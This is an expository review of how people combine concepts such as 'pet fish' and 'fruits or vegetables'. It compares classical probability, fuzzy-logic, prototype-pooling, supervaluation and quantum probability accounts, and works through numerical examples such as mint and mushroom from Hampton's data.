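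For each pair, the participants went through the items four times. With fruits and vegetables, they first judged whether each item belonged to "fruits", "vegetables" and "fruits and vegetables", and then whether it belonged to "fruits", "not vegetables" and "fruits and not vegetables". The last two rounds covered "not fruits and vegetables" and "not fruits and not vegetables" in the same way. Each person made 1,152 judgments on a scale from −3 to +3. The researchers counted a positive score as a "yes", a negative score as a "no" and zero as half a "yes".

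People overextended all four kinds of conjunction, as these examples show.

| Item | One part | Other part | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Fruits: 1.00 | Vegetables: 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Olive | Fruits: 0.53 | Vegetables: 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Pepper | Spices: 0.99 | Not herbs: 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Desk | Not home furnishing: 0.31 | Furniture: 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Goldfish | Not pets: 0.12 | Not farmyard animals: 0.81 | 0.43 |

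No conjunction in the experiment fell below the classical floor. All the violations of the range were at the ceiling.

The wording may have inflated some of these figures. People may have taken "fruits and vegetables", like Hampton's "fruits or vegetables", to mean produce in general, which includes apples. Hampton's phrase "sports which are games" does not suggest such a loose reading. The goldfish result is harder to explain this way, since 43% placed goldfish in "not pets and not farmyard animals" but only 12% in "not pets".

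In a classical model, the weights of the four conjunctions are the four cells of the table. They must therefore add up to 1, and each row and column must add up to the weight of the corresponding single category. For instance, the weight for "fruits" must equal the weight for "fruits and vegetables" plus the weight for "fruits and not vegetables". Aerts and colleagues proved that a classical model exists if and only if all five equations hold, one for the whole table and four for its rows and columns.

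The simplest measure of failure is 1 minus the sum of the four conjunction weights, a difference that is 0 in any classical model. In a companion paper, *A New Fundamental Evidence of Non-Classical Structure in the Combination of Natural Concepts* (2015), Aerts, Sozzo and Veloz report that this difference averaged −0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the four weights added up to 1.81 on average. The difference was negative for all 96 items, ranging from −0.46 for a field mouse to −1.13 for a sculpture. For an apple, the published figures imply weights of about 0.6 for "fruits and vegetables", 0.9 for "fruits and not vegetables", 0.1 for "not fruits and vegetables" and 0.2 for neither.

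Nearly all of the excess appeared when people judged combinations. The same figures imply that the weights for a category and its negation added up to about 1.05 on average, close to the classical value of 1, so negation alone does not explain the excess.

Chance is also a poor explanation, because the deviations were statistically significant for every item, even after correcting for the number of tests. The sample is unclear, however. Sozzo (2014), in *Conjunction and Negation of Natural Concepts*, reports what appear to be the same weights for the first two conjunctions, but describes 80 people judging the single categories and 40 judging the conjunctions. The figure of −0.81 uses only the conjunctions, so it does not depend on who judged the single categories. If the same 40 people judged all four conjunctions, they accepted on average nearly two of the four, even though the four are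 mutually exclusive.

Aerts and colleagues make the stronger claim that the deviation is practically the same for every item and every pair of categories, which they see as evidence of a non-classical mechanism in how people form concepts. Their data do not support so much uniformity. The average deviation was −0.92 for home furnishing and furniture but −0.71 for pets and farmyard animals. They based their argument partly on how well a nearly flat straight line fitted the deviations, but they had first sorted the values from smallest to largest, and most sets of numbers look fairly straight once sorted. The line also rose by 0.004 per item, or nearly 0.4 over 96 items.

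They also argue that the size of the deviation supports their quantum model, in which a conjunction's weight is largely an average of the weights of its parts. Suppose people simply averaged, so that μ(A and B) was half of μ(A) + μ(B), and likewise for the other three conjunctions. Each single weight would then enter two of the four conjunctions, at half its value each time. The four conjunctions would add up to

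μ(A) + μ(not A) + μ(B) + μ(not B),

which is 2 if negation works classically. The deviation would be −1, and −0.81 is much closer to that than to 0.

This calculation suggests that people do something like averaging, but it uses no quantum theory. Any psychological theory in which people average would predict the same number. Pure guessing would too, because four weights of 0.5 add up to 2. People were clearly not guessing about everything, since all of them called an apple a fruit. But the figure of −0.81 alone cannot distinguish quantum averaging from ordinary averaging.

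### What the proofs assume

The proofs are about events and their probabilities. To apply them to the words and answers in an experiment, a researcher has to assume that a word refers to the same event in every question and that people's answers give that event's probability. If the weights violate the conditions, either at least one of these assumptions is false or there is no classical model.

The first row of the table relies on the same-event assumption. It divides A into the part inside B and the part outside B, which makes sense only if "A" means the same thing alone and in the conjunction. Hampton suspected that "vehicle" has a broader meaning in "vehicles which are not machines". If so, the people who accepted the phrase were not judging a subset of what "vehicle" covers alone, and the phrase can have a higher weight than "vehicle" without breaking any law of probability.

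The physicist László Szabó makes a similar point about quantum mechanics in *Is there anything non-classical?* (1996). In the double-slit experiment, particles pass through a barrier with two slits and hit a screen. The probability that a particle reaches a given spot when both slits are open is not the sum of its probabilities when only one or only the other is open. Szabó argues that this is consistent with classical probability, though textbooks often present it as a failure, because Kolmogorov's axioms relate probabilities under one common set of conditions and the experiment involves three. "The particle arrives with both slits open" is not the disjunction of "it arrives with only slit 1 open" and "it arrives with only slit 2 open", so no axiom requires the probabilities to add.

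Pitowsky drew a related distinction, which Abramsky quotes. Boole's conditions are valid for events whose frequencies researchers can measure in a single sample, but may fail when the measurements require more than one. Surveys don't fit neatly into either category, because the same 40 people can answer every question, but nobody can hear "fish" alone and as part of "pet fish" at the same time.

The assumption about answers can fail even if meanings stay fixed. Aerts and colleagues treat the share of "yes" answers as the probability that an item belongs to a category. But a person may say "yes" because the item resembles the category closely enough, or because "no" seems too harsh for an item that fits half of the description. The share then measures how many people found the fit good enough. There is no reason to expect that fewer people will find the fit good enough for a conjunction than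 for each part.

### A separate event for every context

If the trouble comes from treating different events as one, an obvious remedy is to give them different names. *Some Examples of Contextuality in Physics* (de Barros and Oas, 2015) shows how this works with three properties, X, Y and Z, each either true or false. Observers can check only two at a time, and the two results are always opposite. No single assignment of values can produce this. If X is true, for example, Y and Z must both be false, but they must also be opposite to each other.

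Now let "X when checked with Y" and "X when checked with Z" be separate variables, and likewise for Y and Z. This gives six variables in three pairs, and each pair can have opposite values without affecting the others. The contradiction came from assuming that X has the same value whichever property the observers check with it.

The same step gives mint a classical model. Let the three events be "a person calls mint a food when asked only that", "a person calls mint a plant when asked only that" and "a person calls mint a food and a plant". Three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways. We can assign each combination a probability by treating the answers as independent and multiplying. Three "yes" answers, for example, get 0.87 × 0.81 × 0.90, or about 0.63. All eight probabilities are positive, and together they add up to 1 and reproduce the three weights exactly.

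When the same people answer every question, an even simpler model uses the participants as the sample space and treats each event as the set of people who said "yes" to a particular question. Kolmogorov's axioms hold for these sets however inconsistent the participants are. The observed violation therefore means that the people who accept "A and B" are not exactly the people who accept A and B separately.

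This remedy works for any data, so a successful fit is no evidence that the model is right. Had mint's weight as a food and a plant been 0.1 instead of 0.9, the same multiplication would have produced an equally good model. The model also doesn't explain why overextension is common and double overextension is rare, or why birds dominate pets. Someone who knew how people judge "food" and "plant" could infer nothing about "food and plant", because the model contains no link between the separate events.

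The relabeled model can't predict anything without an account of how a word's meaning changes with context. Hampton's suggestion that "kitchen utensils" narrows the meaning of "household appliance" is a small example of such an account. It makes the testable prediction that a toaster, unlike an electric toothbrush, should not lose support in the disjunction.

The Brussels group does not defend the same-event assumption either. In *Generalizing Prototype Theory*, Aerts, Broekaert and colleagues (2016) describe a concept as being in a state that context can change. Participants who were told that a man's choice of pet shows he is a weird person rated snakes and spiders very highly as pets. On this view, "pet" alone and "pet" in "pet fish" are different states of one concept, so there is no reason to expect a single classical space to cover both. Szabó would agree that one must keep track of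 the conditions, but he concludes that classical probability is then sufficient and a quantum theory of probability is unnecessary. Aerts and colleagues look to the mathematics of quantum mechanics for a general theory of how the states are related.

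## Can the judgments be explained without a new kind of probability?

Any set of answers fits classical probability if every question gets its own event, but this doesn't explain how a person gets from "pet" and "fish" to "pet fish". Since the early 1980s, psychologists and logicians have proposed several accounts of that step without using quantum theory. Some have looked for a better rule for combining grades of membership, and others have started from the properties people associate with each concept.

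### Other rules for fuzzy grades

Osherson and Smith aimed their 1981 argument at Zadeh's minimum rule, but Zadeh had always allowed other rules. According to Hampton's *The combination of prototype concepts* (1991), Zadeh's 1982 reply was close to multiplying the two grades and rescaling the result. Rescaling can produce the guppy effect. Suppose a guppy is graded 0.4 as a pet and 0.6 as a fish, so the product is 0.24. If the highest product for any animal is 0.25, dividing every product by 0.25 gives the guppy a grade of 0.96 as a pet fish. Later fuzzy logicians, including Radim Belohlavek and George Klir, have also objected that the minimum is only one of many possible rules.

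Another option is to average the two grades. In a chapter for a book edited by Belohlavek and Klir, Hampton suggests that the geometric mean, the square root of the grades' product, may come closest to his data on conjunctions. An item with grades of 0.9 in one category and 0.4 in the other gets √0.36, or 0.6, in the conjunction. If the borderline is 0.5, the item falls outside the second category but inside the conjunction, which is overextension. An item graded 0.5 in both categories also gets 0.5 in the conjunction, which seems right for someone who can't decide about either. Multiplying the grades would give 0.25. Formulas like this, with weights fitted to the data, accounted for about 94% of the variation in items' average ratings.

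However, an average can never exceed both of the values being averaged, so it can't produce the guppy effect. Multiplying and rescaling can, but the right amount of rescaling depends on the pair of concepts, because pets and fish hardly overlap while sports and games overlap a great deal. Hampton gives "poultry" and "bird" as an extreme case. All poultry are birds, so how well something fits "bird which is poultry" should depend almost entirely on how well it fits "poultry".

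A rule for grades also has to allow for dominance. If some fact about the two sets makes sports dominate games, the obvious candidate is their size, but Hampton reports that size does not predict which category dominates. Disjunctions raise a similar problem. People called beer drinking a hobby but left it out of "hobbies or games", and they accepted coconuts as "fruits or vegetables" more readily than as either alone. A fuzzy rule can describe the judgments for a given pair of concepts, but the choice of rule depends on what the concepts are about, and the grades do not contain that information.

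### Changing one property of a noun

Smith, Osherson and colleagues (1988), in *Combining Prototypes*, turned from grades to properties. In their selective modification model, a noun's prototype is a list of attributes, such as color, shape and texture. Each attribute has "votes" for its possible values, and a weight that reflects how well it distinguishes the category from rival categories. For an apple, color might have 25 votes for red and 5 for green. An adjective moves all of its attribute's votes to the value it names and increases the attribute's weight.

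To score an object on an attribute, we count the votes it shares with the prototype, subtract the votes that only one of them has, and multiply by the attribute's weight. In the researchers' illustration, the prototype for "apple" has 25 votes for red and 5 for green, and a typical red apple has 30 for red. They share 25 votes and each has 5 unmatched, so the apple gets 15 points for color. Shape and texture add about 6. A brown apple also gets about 6 for shape and texture, but it gets −60 for color because none of the color votes match. In the prototype for "brown apple", all 30 color votes have moved to brown and color counts double, so the same object gets 60 for color.

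| Object | Score as "apple" | Score as "red apple" | Score as "brown apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | 21 | 66 | −114 |
| Brown apple | −54 | −114 | 66 |

Adding the matching adjective raises the red apple's score by 45 points and the brown apple's by 120, the same pattern as in Smith and Osherson's earlier ratings of pictures.

To test the model, the researchers gave 30 students 90 seconds to list the properties of each of 15 fruits, and another 30 did the same for vegetables. Each property got one vote for every student who mentioned it. A further 30 students then rated how typical each item was of "fruit", "vegetable" and phrases such as "red fruit" and "long vegetable". The correlation between predicted and actual ratings averaged about 0.70, and reached 0.88 for the four vegetable phrases. The model did badly on "white fruit" and "long fruit", where there was little variation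 to predict because few of the fruits were white or long. Some of the agreement comes from fitting, since the researchers adjusted four numbers to match the ratings, separately for fruits and vegetables.

The assumption that an adjective changes only one attribute is probably too strong. Douglas Medin and Edward Shoben found in 1988 that people consider small spoons more typical than large ones, but large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones. "Wooden" therefore seems to affect size as well as material. Smith and colleagues replied that people may simply remember the wooden spoons they have seen. They acknowledged other gaps, since "fake" changes many attributes at once and people need general knowledge to work out that an apartment dog is probably small and quiet.

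The model also doesn't explain overextension, which concerns membership. On the three attributes above, a round, smooth, red tomato gets the same 66 points for "red apple" as a red apple. More attributes would lower the tomato's score, but Hampton argues that the heavy weight on color would still make other red fruits too similar to red apples. Smith and colleagues meant the model to apply only to typicality. If membership depended on a core definition, as they held, people would overextend only by mistake.

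### Pooling the properties of both concepts

Hampton's composite prototype model covers membership too. In this model, people pool the properties they associate with two concepts and accept an item as a member if it has enough of the pooled properties.

Hampton illustrates this with two concepts, A and B, which have three properties each. An item belongs to A if it has at least two of A's properties, and to B if it has at least two of B's. It then seems natural to require four of the six properties for the conjunction.

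| A properties | B properties | Belongs to A? | Belongs to B? | Belongs to "A and B"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with 4 of 6 |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | No | Yes, with 4 of 6 |

The item with three A properties and one B property is overextended, because its perfect match with A makes up for its poor match with B. Underextension is impossible in this example, since two properties of each kind already make four. Double overextension is also impossible, because an item that fails both categories has at most one property of each kind, or two in total, and four are needed.

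Chater and colleagues found more overextension with three categories than with two, as their compensation hypothesis predicted. The example shows the same pattern when extended to three categories, if every mixture of properties is equally common. With two categories, 22 of the 64 possible mixtures qualify for the conjunction, and 6 of those (27%) fail one of the categories. With three categories and a requirement of six properties out of nine, 130 of 512 mixtures qualify, and 66 of those (51%) fail at least one category.

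These results depend on how many properties people require. If the conjunction of A and B required five properties out of six, overextension would disappear, and every item with two properties of each kind would be underextended. The model has no independent way of setting this number. Hampton infers from the judgments themselves that people set it low.

Hampton's experiment with cartoon faces gives better evidence for pooling. He selected faces that everyone classified as children but that were borderline between happy and sad. If people decided separately whether a face was a child and whether it was happy, only the second decision should have been in doubt. But they were more likely to accept a face as a "happy child" when it looked more typically childlike. Hampton argues that no theory with two independent decisions can explain this. However, a typically happy or sad expression did not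 compensate for a borderline age.

### Lost and emergent properties

In the full model, properties differ in importance. A property that is necessary for either concept is necessary for the conjunction. Otherwise its importance is roughly the average of its importance for the two concepts, and people drop properties that matter little. When two properties conflict, people usually drop the less essential one. Fins and gills are more essential to fish than legs and lungs are to pets, so pet fish have fins and gills. Like other pets, they live indoors and nobody is expected to eat them. A guppy matches "pet" on two of these four attributes, "fish" on the other two and "pet fish" on all four.

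Hampton gives a formula that satisfies the constraints on necessary properties. If a property has importance a for one concept and b for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1, its importance for the conjunction is

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

A property has importance 1 if it is necessary for a concept and 0 if it is impossible. It keeps that value in the combined concept unless it is necessary for one concept and impossible for the other. In that case the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. This corresponds to an empty category, such as fish that are also birds, if fish must have gills and birds must have lungs.

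To test the model, Hampton had some people list properties for single categories and conjunctions, and others rate how important each property was. The ratings for the parts predicted those for the conjunction with a correlation of about 0.8, and the reliability of the ratings was itself only about 0.85. "Pets which are birds" lost the property "cuddly" from pets and "fly south in winter" from birds. Predictions for this pair improved when Hampton also considered how well a property of one concept fitted with the other. Singing, for instance, suits a pet better than migrating does.

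The model can also explain dominance. A concept with many important properties contributes more of them to the pool, so an item's fit with that concept matters more. The dominant categories in Hampton's experiments did have a larger number of important properties than the others. Word order is harder to explain, because pooling is symmetrical and by itself gives "machines which are vehicles" and "vehicles which are machines" the same prototype.

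Some properties of a conjunction, which Hampton calls emergent, are not in the pool. People said that pet birds live in cages and talk, though they did not consider either property typical of pets or of birds. Many emergent properties come from memory, because people who hear "pet bird" can recall the pet birds they know. Others come from reasoning. Few people have seen a beach bicycle, but people suppose that it has wide tires because narrow ones would sink into the sand. When Hampton asked people to imagine a fruit that was also furniture, some dealt with decay by imagining that the furniture was replaced every week, and others by imagining that the fruit stayed on the vine.

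No rule for merging two lists would produce these answers. Hampton thinks it is unreasonable to expect a theory of combination to predict what people remember about familiar things, but that it should cover the properties they work out for unfamiliar ones. He also acknowledges that the model does not specify how people detect conflicts between properties. The model therefore explains the general pattern of overextension better than it predicts what people will think of a new combination.

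### Making vague words precise

In *Prototype theory and compositionality*, Kamp and Partee (1995) tried to keep more of classical logic by replacing fuzzy logic with supervaluation, which considers every acceptable way of making a vague word precise. In Hampton's example, men above 180 cm are clearly tall and men below 170 cm clearly are not. We can make "tall" precise by choosing any cutoff between those heights. A man of 172 cm is tall for the cutoffs between 170 and 172 cm, which are a fifth of the range, so he is tall to degree 0.2.

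A man of 175 cm is not "tall and not tall" under any cutoff, so that description gets 0. He is "tall or not tall" under every cutoff, so that one gets 1. A rule that uses only the grades of "tall" and "not tall" can't always produce these values. Both grades are 0.5 for this man, so the rule must give "tall and not tall" the same value as "tall and tall", although the first should be 0 and the second 0.5. Fodor and Lepore, however, deny that supervaluation preserves classical logic for sentences that lack truth values.

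Hampton's main objection is that most concepts have no scale like height. To give a tomato a higher degree than an olive as a fruit, Kamp and Partee need a reason to exclude the cases in which an olive is a fruit and a tomato is not. He thinks only similarity to the prototype could provide that reason, but using it would bring typicality back into an account meant to separate typicality from membership. His experiments support the distinction between concepts with a scale and those without one. When people judged pairs of colors between blue and purple, they violated the order of the colors only 8 times in nearly 6,000 trials. For borderline members of categories like fruit, people's judgments of two items were effectively independent.

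Supervaluation also rules out the guppy effect and overextension. Whichever way we make "striped" and "apple" precise, the striped apples are the overlap of two sets. The degree to which something is a striped apple therefore can't exceed the degree to which it is striped or the degree to which it is an apple, and classical probabilities have the same limit. Kamp and Partee recognized that this problem remained.

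Their remedy was recalibration, in which the standard for a word adjusts to the word it is combined with, as the standard for "small" does in "small elephant". An apple with faint stripes is a poor example of a striped thing compared with a zebra, but it may be about as striped as apples get. Suppose that stripedness runs from 0 to 1 for things in general but only from 0 to 0.3 for apples. An apple at 0.24 is 80% of the way up the apple scale, so its recalibrated degree is 0.8. Its degree for the conjunction "striped apple" can therefore exceed the original 0.24, though it can't exceed 0.8.

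Fodor objected to recalibration in a passage reposted online as *104 prototypes and compositionality* (2008). To judge whether something is a typical red for a fire engine, a person has to know what color people paint fire engines, and neither "red" nor "fire engine" contains that information. He also argued that the procedure is circular, because a "striped apple" has to be compared with other striped apples, and a person must already understand the phrase to pick them out. Comparing it with all apples, as in the example above, would avoid the circularity but still require knowing how much striping apples tend to have.

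### Probability and the content of a concept

Supervaluation without recalibration keeps both classical probability and the rule that a conjunction is an overlap, so it can't explain overextension. Pooling keeps classical probability but drops the overlap rule. If everyone agrees that an item has three A properties and one B property, the membership weights are 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for "A and B". Counting properties is enough to produce these weights, even though the weight for "A and B" exceeds the classical ceiling.

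If people disagree about an item's properties, we can give each possible set of properties an ordinary probability. "At least two A properties", "at least two B properties" and "at least four properties in all" are then three events in one probability space that obeys Kolmogorov's axioms, but the third is not the intersection of the other two. Unlike the separate events for mint, these three all depend on the same properties, so experiments can refute the model.

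This requires that people do not always understand a combined phrase as naming a subset, and some say so when asked. Participants in one of Hampton's experiments accepted blackboards as school furniture but not as furniture. They agreed that school furniture is a type of furniture, but when they had to choose between "All school furniture is also furniture" and "Some school furniture is not furniture", many chose the second.

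It is less clear whether a concept's content then depends on the concept it is combined with. In an experiment by Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben, people read about an animal and then about a cow. They connected the two more easily if someone had milked the animal than if someone had wanted to ride it. Roth and Shoben concluded that the context had changed the concept of an animal. Smith and colleagues replied that readers may have built a new concept, such as "milkable farm animal", without changing the old one. In their view, the meaning of a simple concept is relatively fixed.

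The same reply can be made about pooling. A person who has just thought about pet fish still remembers that pets are typically cuddly. But "pet" contributes different properties to "pet fish" than to "pet rabbit". If people selected those properties using only what they associate with the two words, the combined prototype would still be a function of its parts. Emergent properties show that people also draw on their knowledge of the world. Hampton and Jönsson, in *Typicality and Compositionality*, accept that the prototype approach treats concepts as non-compositional.

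## How do quantum probability models combine concepts?

Quantum models of concepts use mathematics that physicists developed for particles, but their proponents do not claim the brain is a quantum device. In *Contextualizing Concepts Using a Mathematical Generalization of the Quantum Formalism*, Gabora and Aerts (2002) compare this use of the mathematics to that of chaos theory, which scientists developed for inorganic systems and later applied to living and social ones. Neurons could follow classical physics while the statistics of people's answers follow quantum rules.

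The main reason for using quantum probability is a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aerts, Gabora and Sozzo (2012), in *Concepts and Their Dynamics*, imagine a survey in which 21 of 100 people say they smoke and 31 say they favor nuclear energy. Each person either was or was not a smoker before the survey, so the probability of 0.21 reflects only the researchers' lack of knowledge. But some people formed an opinion about nuclear energy only when asked. Aerts and colleagues think quantum probability suits answers formed this way.

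The survey alone does not show that classical probability is inadequate, since coin tosses obey Kolmogorov's axioms even though a coin has no result until someone tosses it. The case for a quantum model has to come from how the answers to different questions are related.

### States, projections and superpositions

Classical probability represents the answer "yes" as a set of outcomes, while quantum probability represents it as a direction in space, or as a plane or larger region made up of directions. The state vector, an arrow of length 1, represents the situation before anyone answers.

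For example, let the horizontal axis represent "yes" and the vertical axis "no". An arrow of length 1 pointing 30° above the horizontal has the coordinates (0.866, 0.5). To find the probability of "yes", we project the arrow straight down onto the "yes" axis and square the length of the projection. This gives 0.866², or 0.75. The probability of "no" is 0.5², or 0.25. By Pythagoras's theorem, the two probabilities add up to the squared length of the arrow, which is 1.

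Quantum models differ from classical probability when we add arrows. Let the arrow above represent concept A, and let (0.5, −0.866), which is at right angles to it, represent concept B. The probability of "yes" is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The superposition of A and B is their sum, rescaled to have length 1. We add the coordinates and divide by √2, which gives (0.966, −0.259). The probability of "yes" for this combination is 0.93, higher than for either concept alone.

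If we reverse the arrow for B, to (−0.5, 0.866), B's own probabilities stay the same because squaring removes the signs. But the superposition becomes (0.259, 0.966), and the probability of "yes" falls to 0.07.

The average of 0.75 and 0.25 is 0.5, and both superpositions differ from it by 0.43. This difference, the interference term, arises because coordinates, unlike probabilities, can be negative and so can cancel each other. With complex coordinates, the interference can also take any value between the two extremes.

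### Context as a change of state

Gabora and Aerts first used a more general framework, the state-context-property formalism. It describes a concept by three sets and two functions:

- the states that the concept can be in
- the contexts that can affect it
- the properties that it can have
- the probability that a given context changes one state into another
- the weight of each property, from 0 to 1, in a given state.

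In the 2002 version, the context can change too, because a person who has just interpreted a situation may then see it differently.

When no context affects a concept, it is in its ground state, which Aerts and colleagues compare to a prototype. The word "fish" acts as a context that moves "pet" into a state in which a guppy is highly typical. Similarly, "stone" moves "lion" into a state in which "being alive" no longer applies. A context acts like a measurement in physics, which changes a particle's state in a partly unpredictable way.

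This lets the formalism represent emergent properties. For example, "talks" can have a low weight in the ground state of "pet" and a high one in the context "bird". But the formalism does not calculate these weights, so researchers have to measure them for each context. Gabora and Aerts accept that it may be impossible to predict exactly how knowledge of the world will affect every combination. They suggest that one way to construct a combination is to hold a property fixed. "Pet" with "swims" always true comes close to "pet fish", though they warn that this method will not work in general.

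The formalism includes both classical and quantum mechanics as special cases, so its ability to describe changes of context is not evidence for quantum probability.

### The average and the interference term

In *Quantum Structure in Cognition*, Aerts (2008) proposes that when people combine two concepts, A and B, they form a new concept whose state is the superposition of the states of A and B.

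To derive the membership weight of an item such as mint, let a be the part of A's arrow that lies in the "yes" region, and b the corresponding part of B's arrow. Then μ(A) is the squared length of a, and μ(B) is the squared length of b. The "yes" part of the superposition is (a + b)/√2. The squared length of a + b is the squared length of a, plus that of b, plus twice their inner product, which is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Dividing by 2 gives

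μ(A and B) = (μ(A) + μ(B))/2 + I,

where the interference term I is the inner product of a and b, or its real part if the coordinates are complex.

Aerts assumes that the arrows for A and B are at right angles, so dividing their sum by √2 gives an arrow of length 1. An item can still belong to both categories, because the arrows represent the concepts and not their members.

The assumption also limits the interference. An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so the size of I cannot exceed √(μ(A)μ(B)). Since the complete arrows are at right angles, the contributions of their "yes" and "no" parts must cancel, so the size of I cannot exceed √((1 − μ(A))(1 − μ(B))) either. I equals the smaller of these limits multiplied by the cosine of an interference angle, θ. The interference is most positive when θ is 0°, zero at 90° and most negative at 180°.

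Much of what the model explains comes from averaging the two concepts' membership weights. By classical standards, this average tends to be too high for "and" and too low for "or", so overextended conjunctions and underextended disjunctions have the same explanation in the model. Aerts and colleagues report that Hampton's conjunction weights correlate more strongly with the average than with the minimum, and his disjunction weights more strongly with the average than with the maximum. Hampton's averaging rule and his pooling model lead to similar expectations. The interference term can raise a weight above both of the original ones, so the model also allows for double overextension.

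### The logical sector

The same superposition represents both "A and B" and "A or B", so something else must distinguish them. The superposition also cannot fit some judgments that nearly follow classical logic. In Hampton's data, "cave" has a membership weight of 0.28 as a building, 0.95 as a dwelling and 0.28 as both. The average of the first two weights is 0.62, and interference can change this by at most 0.19, so the superposition gives at least 0.43.

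Aerts therefore adds a part in which people think of two copies of the item. They decide whether one copy belongs to A and whether the other belongs to B, and then apply the logical rule to the two answers. This gives μ(A)μ(B) for "and", and μ(A) + μ(B) − μ(A)μ(B) for "or".

A Fock space holds both parts. Physicists use such spaces for systems in which the number of particles is not fixed. Here, an emergent sector contains the single new concept, and a logical sector contains the pair of separate concepts. If the logical sector has weight m² and the emergent sector has weight n², with m² + n² = 1, the complete formula is

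μ(A and B) = m² μ(A)μ(B) + n² [(μ(A) + μ(B))/2 + I].

For "or", μ(A) + μ(B) − μ(A)μ(B) replaces the product. The cave fits with a logical weight of 0.96 and no interference.

Aerts takes the formula to show that human thought is a superposition of logical and emergent reasoning. However, the formula contains no interference between the two sectors, so it gives the same result as an ordinary mixture in which people use the product rule a fraction m² of the time and judge the combination as a whole the rest of the time. Membership weights therefore cannot show that a person reasons in both ways at once.

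The logical sector also departs from classical logic, because its product rule treats two judgments as independent even when one is the negation of the other. *Quantum Structure in Cognition and the Foundations of Human Reasoning* (Aerts, Sozzo and Veloz, 2014) discusses a man whom 1% of people call tall, 95% call not tall and 15% call "tall and not tall". It fits these figures approximately with a logical weight of 0.77. Classical logic gives a contradiction a probability of 0, but the product rule gives 0.01 × 0.95, or about 0.01. For a man whom half the people call tall and half call not tall, the rule would give 0.25.

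### Fitting mint

Mint's weights are 0.87 as a food, 0.81 as a plant and 0.90 as both. Aerts and colleagues set the logical weight to 0.3 and the emergent weight to 0.7. The rest of the fit goes as follows:

1. The product of 0.87 and 0.81 is 0.705, so the logical sector contributes 0.3 × 0.705, or 0.211.
2. The emergent sector has to contribute the remaining 0.689. Its own value must therefore be 0.689/0.7, or 0.984.
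3. The average of 0.87 and 0.81 is 0.84, so the interference term must be 0.144.
4. The two limits on the interference are √(0.87 × 0.81), or 0.839, and √(0.13 × 0.19), or 0.157. The smaller one applies, and 0.144 is within it.
5. The cosine of the interference angle is 0.144/0.157, or about 0.91, so the angle is about 24°.

Aerts and colleagues give the angle as 50.21°, but that would produce a weight of 0.87 instead of 0.90.

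Suitable arrows exist. In this example, the first two of three coordinates make up the "yes" region. "Food" is (0.933, 0, 0.361), and "plant" is (0.169, 0.884, −0.436) multiplied by a complex number with an angle of 24°. The squares of the "yes" coordinates add up to 0.87 for food and 0.81 for plant. The arrows share only the first "yes" coordinate, so the limit is 0.933 × 0.169, or 0.157. The complex number reduces this to 0.144.

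Other combinations of logical weight and angle fit equally well. With no logical sector, for example, an angle of about 68° gives 0.90. Some angle fits for every logical weight from 0 to 0.33, so the data do not determine the angle. Aerts and colleagues conclude that emergent reasoning dominates for mint, and within the model this holds whichever combination they choose, because the emergent weight must be at least 0.67.

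### The mushroom

The mushroom is a harder case. Its weights are 0 as a fruit, 0.5 as a vegetable and 0.9 as "fruits or vegetables". Since μ(A) is 0, there can be no interference. The emergent sector therefore gives the average of the first two weights, 0.25, and the logical sector gives 0.5. No mixture of the two sectors exceeds 0.5, so the formula cannot produce 0.9.

The same problem affects every item whose weight in a disjunction is greater than μ(A) + μ(B). The interference term is at most √(μ(A)μ(B)), which is never greater than the average of μ(A) and μ(B), so the emergent sector gives at most twice that average, which is μ(A) + μ(B). The logical sector never gives more than this either, so the formula can produce weights below the classical minimum for "or", but not above the classical maximum.

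Of the 24 items that Hampton tested with "fruits or vegetables", 11 are above this ceiling, including garlic, broccoli and coconut. The quantum formula also fails for the peanut, which has weights of 0.3 for "fruits", 0.1 for "vegetables" and 0.4 for "fruits or vegetables". The formula gives at most 0.373 for the combination, while classical probability can give 0.4 if nobody considers the peanut both a fruit and a vegetable. The quantum formula therefore fails for half of the 24 items.

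Aerts says only that a Fock space can usually accommodate items that interference alone cannot. Yet Aerts and colleagues use the mushroom as their main example of an emergent concept. They suggest that people tend to place something under "fruits or vegetables" when it makes them wonder which of the two it is. This may explain people's answers well, but the formula does not capture it.

Aerts does fit the mushroom with a different model, which represents each item by eight real coordinates and gives "fruits or vegetables" an axis of its own that belongs to neither "fruits" nor "vegetables". The squares of the mushroom's coordinates are 0.5 on an axis for vegetables that are not fruits, 0.4 on the new axis and 0.1 on an axis for things outside all three categories. Adding 0.5 and 0.4 gives the required 0.9.

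For this pair of concepts, however, Aerts aligns all three categories with the same set of axes, so the squared coordinates behave like classical probabilities, without interference. In effect, the model has 40% of people accepting the mushroom in the disjunction but in neither category. This restates the data, much as the classical model with separate events did for mint. The model is also very permissive. If we again treat the three weights as a point in a cube, these axes alone can fit five sixths of the cube, compared with one sixth for a classical disjunction.

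In their 2012 paper, Aerts and colleagues instead model how likely people are to pick the mushroom when choosing one good example of "fruits", of "vegetables" and of "fruits or vegetables" from the 24 items. Nobody had run this experiment, so they estimated the results from Hampton's ratings. The mushroom's estimated probabilities are 0.014, 0.055 and 0.060 respectively, which fit an interference angle of about 19°. But a 6% probability of being picked is a different quantity from 90% acceptance as a member.

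This version has the advantage of using one state of "fruits" for all 24 items. It also produces striking pictures of the items in a pattern like that of light waves passing through stressed material. But each item still has its own angle, and Aerts and colleagues drew the pattern with a function that had 25 adjustable terms, which can fit 24 given values whether or not there are any waves between them.

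### Free parameters, small samples and the negation effect

The two-sector formula uses two adjustable numbers, the sector weight and the angle, to fit one observation, the combination's weight, so a successful fit is weak evidence for the theory. Order effects add to the problem because Aerts and colleagues accommodate the difference between "A and B" and "B and A" by giving each phrase its own angle, but the model does not predict which order should have the higher weight.

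The arrows in the three-dimensional version also depend on the item. "Food" has one arrow when people judge mint and another when they judge garlic, which fits poorly with the idea that an arrow represents the state of a concept. Aerts acknowledges that the combined concept has no single fixed state in this version, and designed the eight-dimensional model partly to solve this problem. In that model, all the items tested with a pair of concepts must share the same regions for A, B and their combination. Aerts argues that the model therefore does more than fit parameters, and reports that only a narrow range of angles worked for two of the disjunctions. The shared regions do constrain the model, but by Aerts's count each item still has one more adjustable number than weights to explain.

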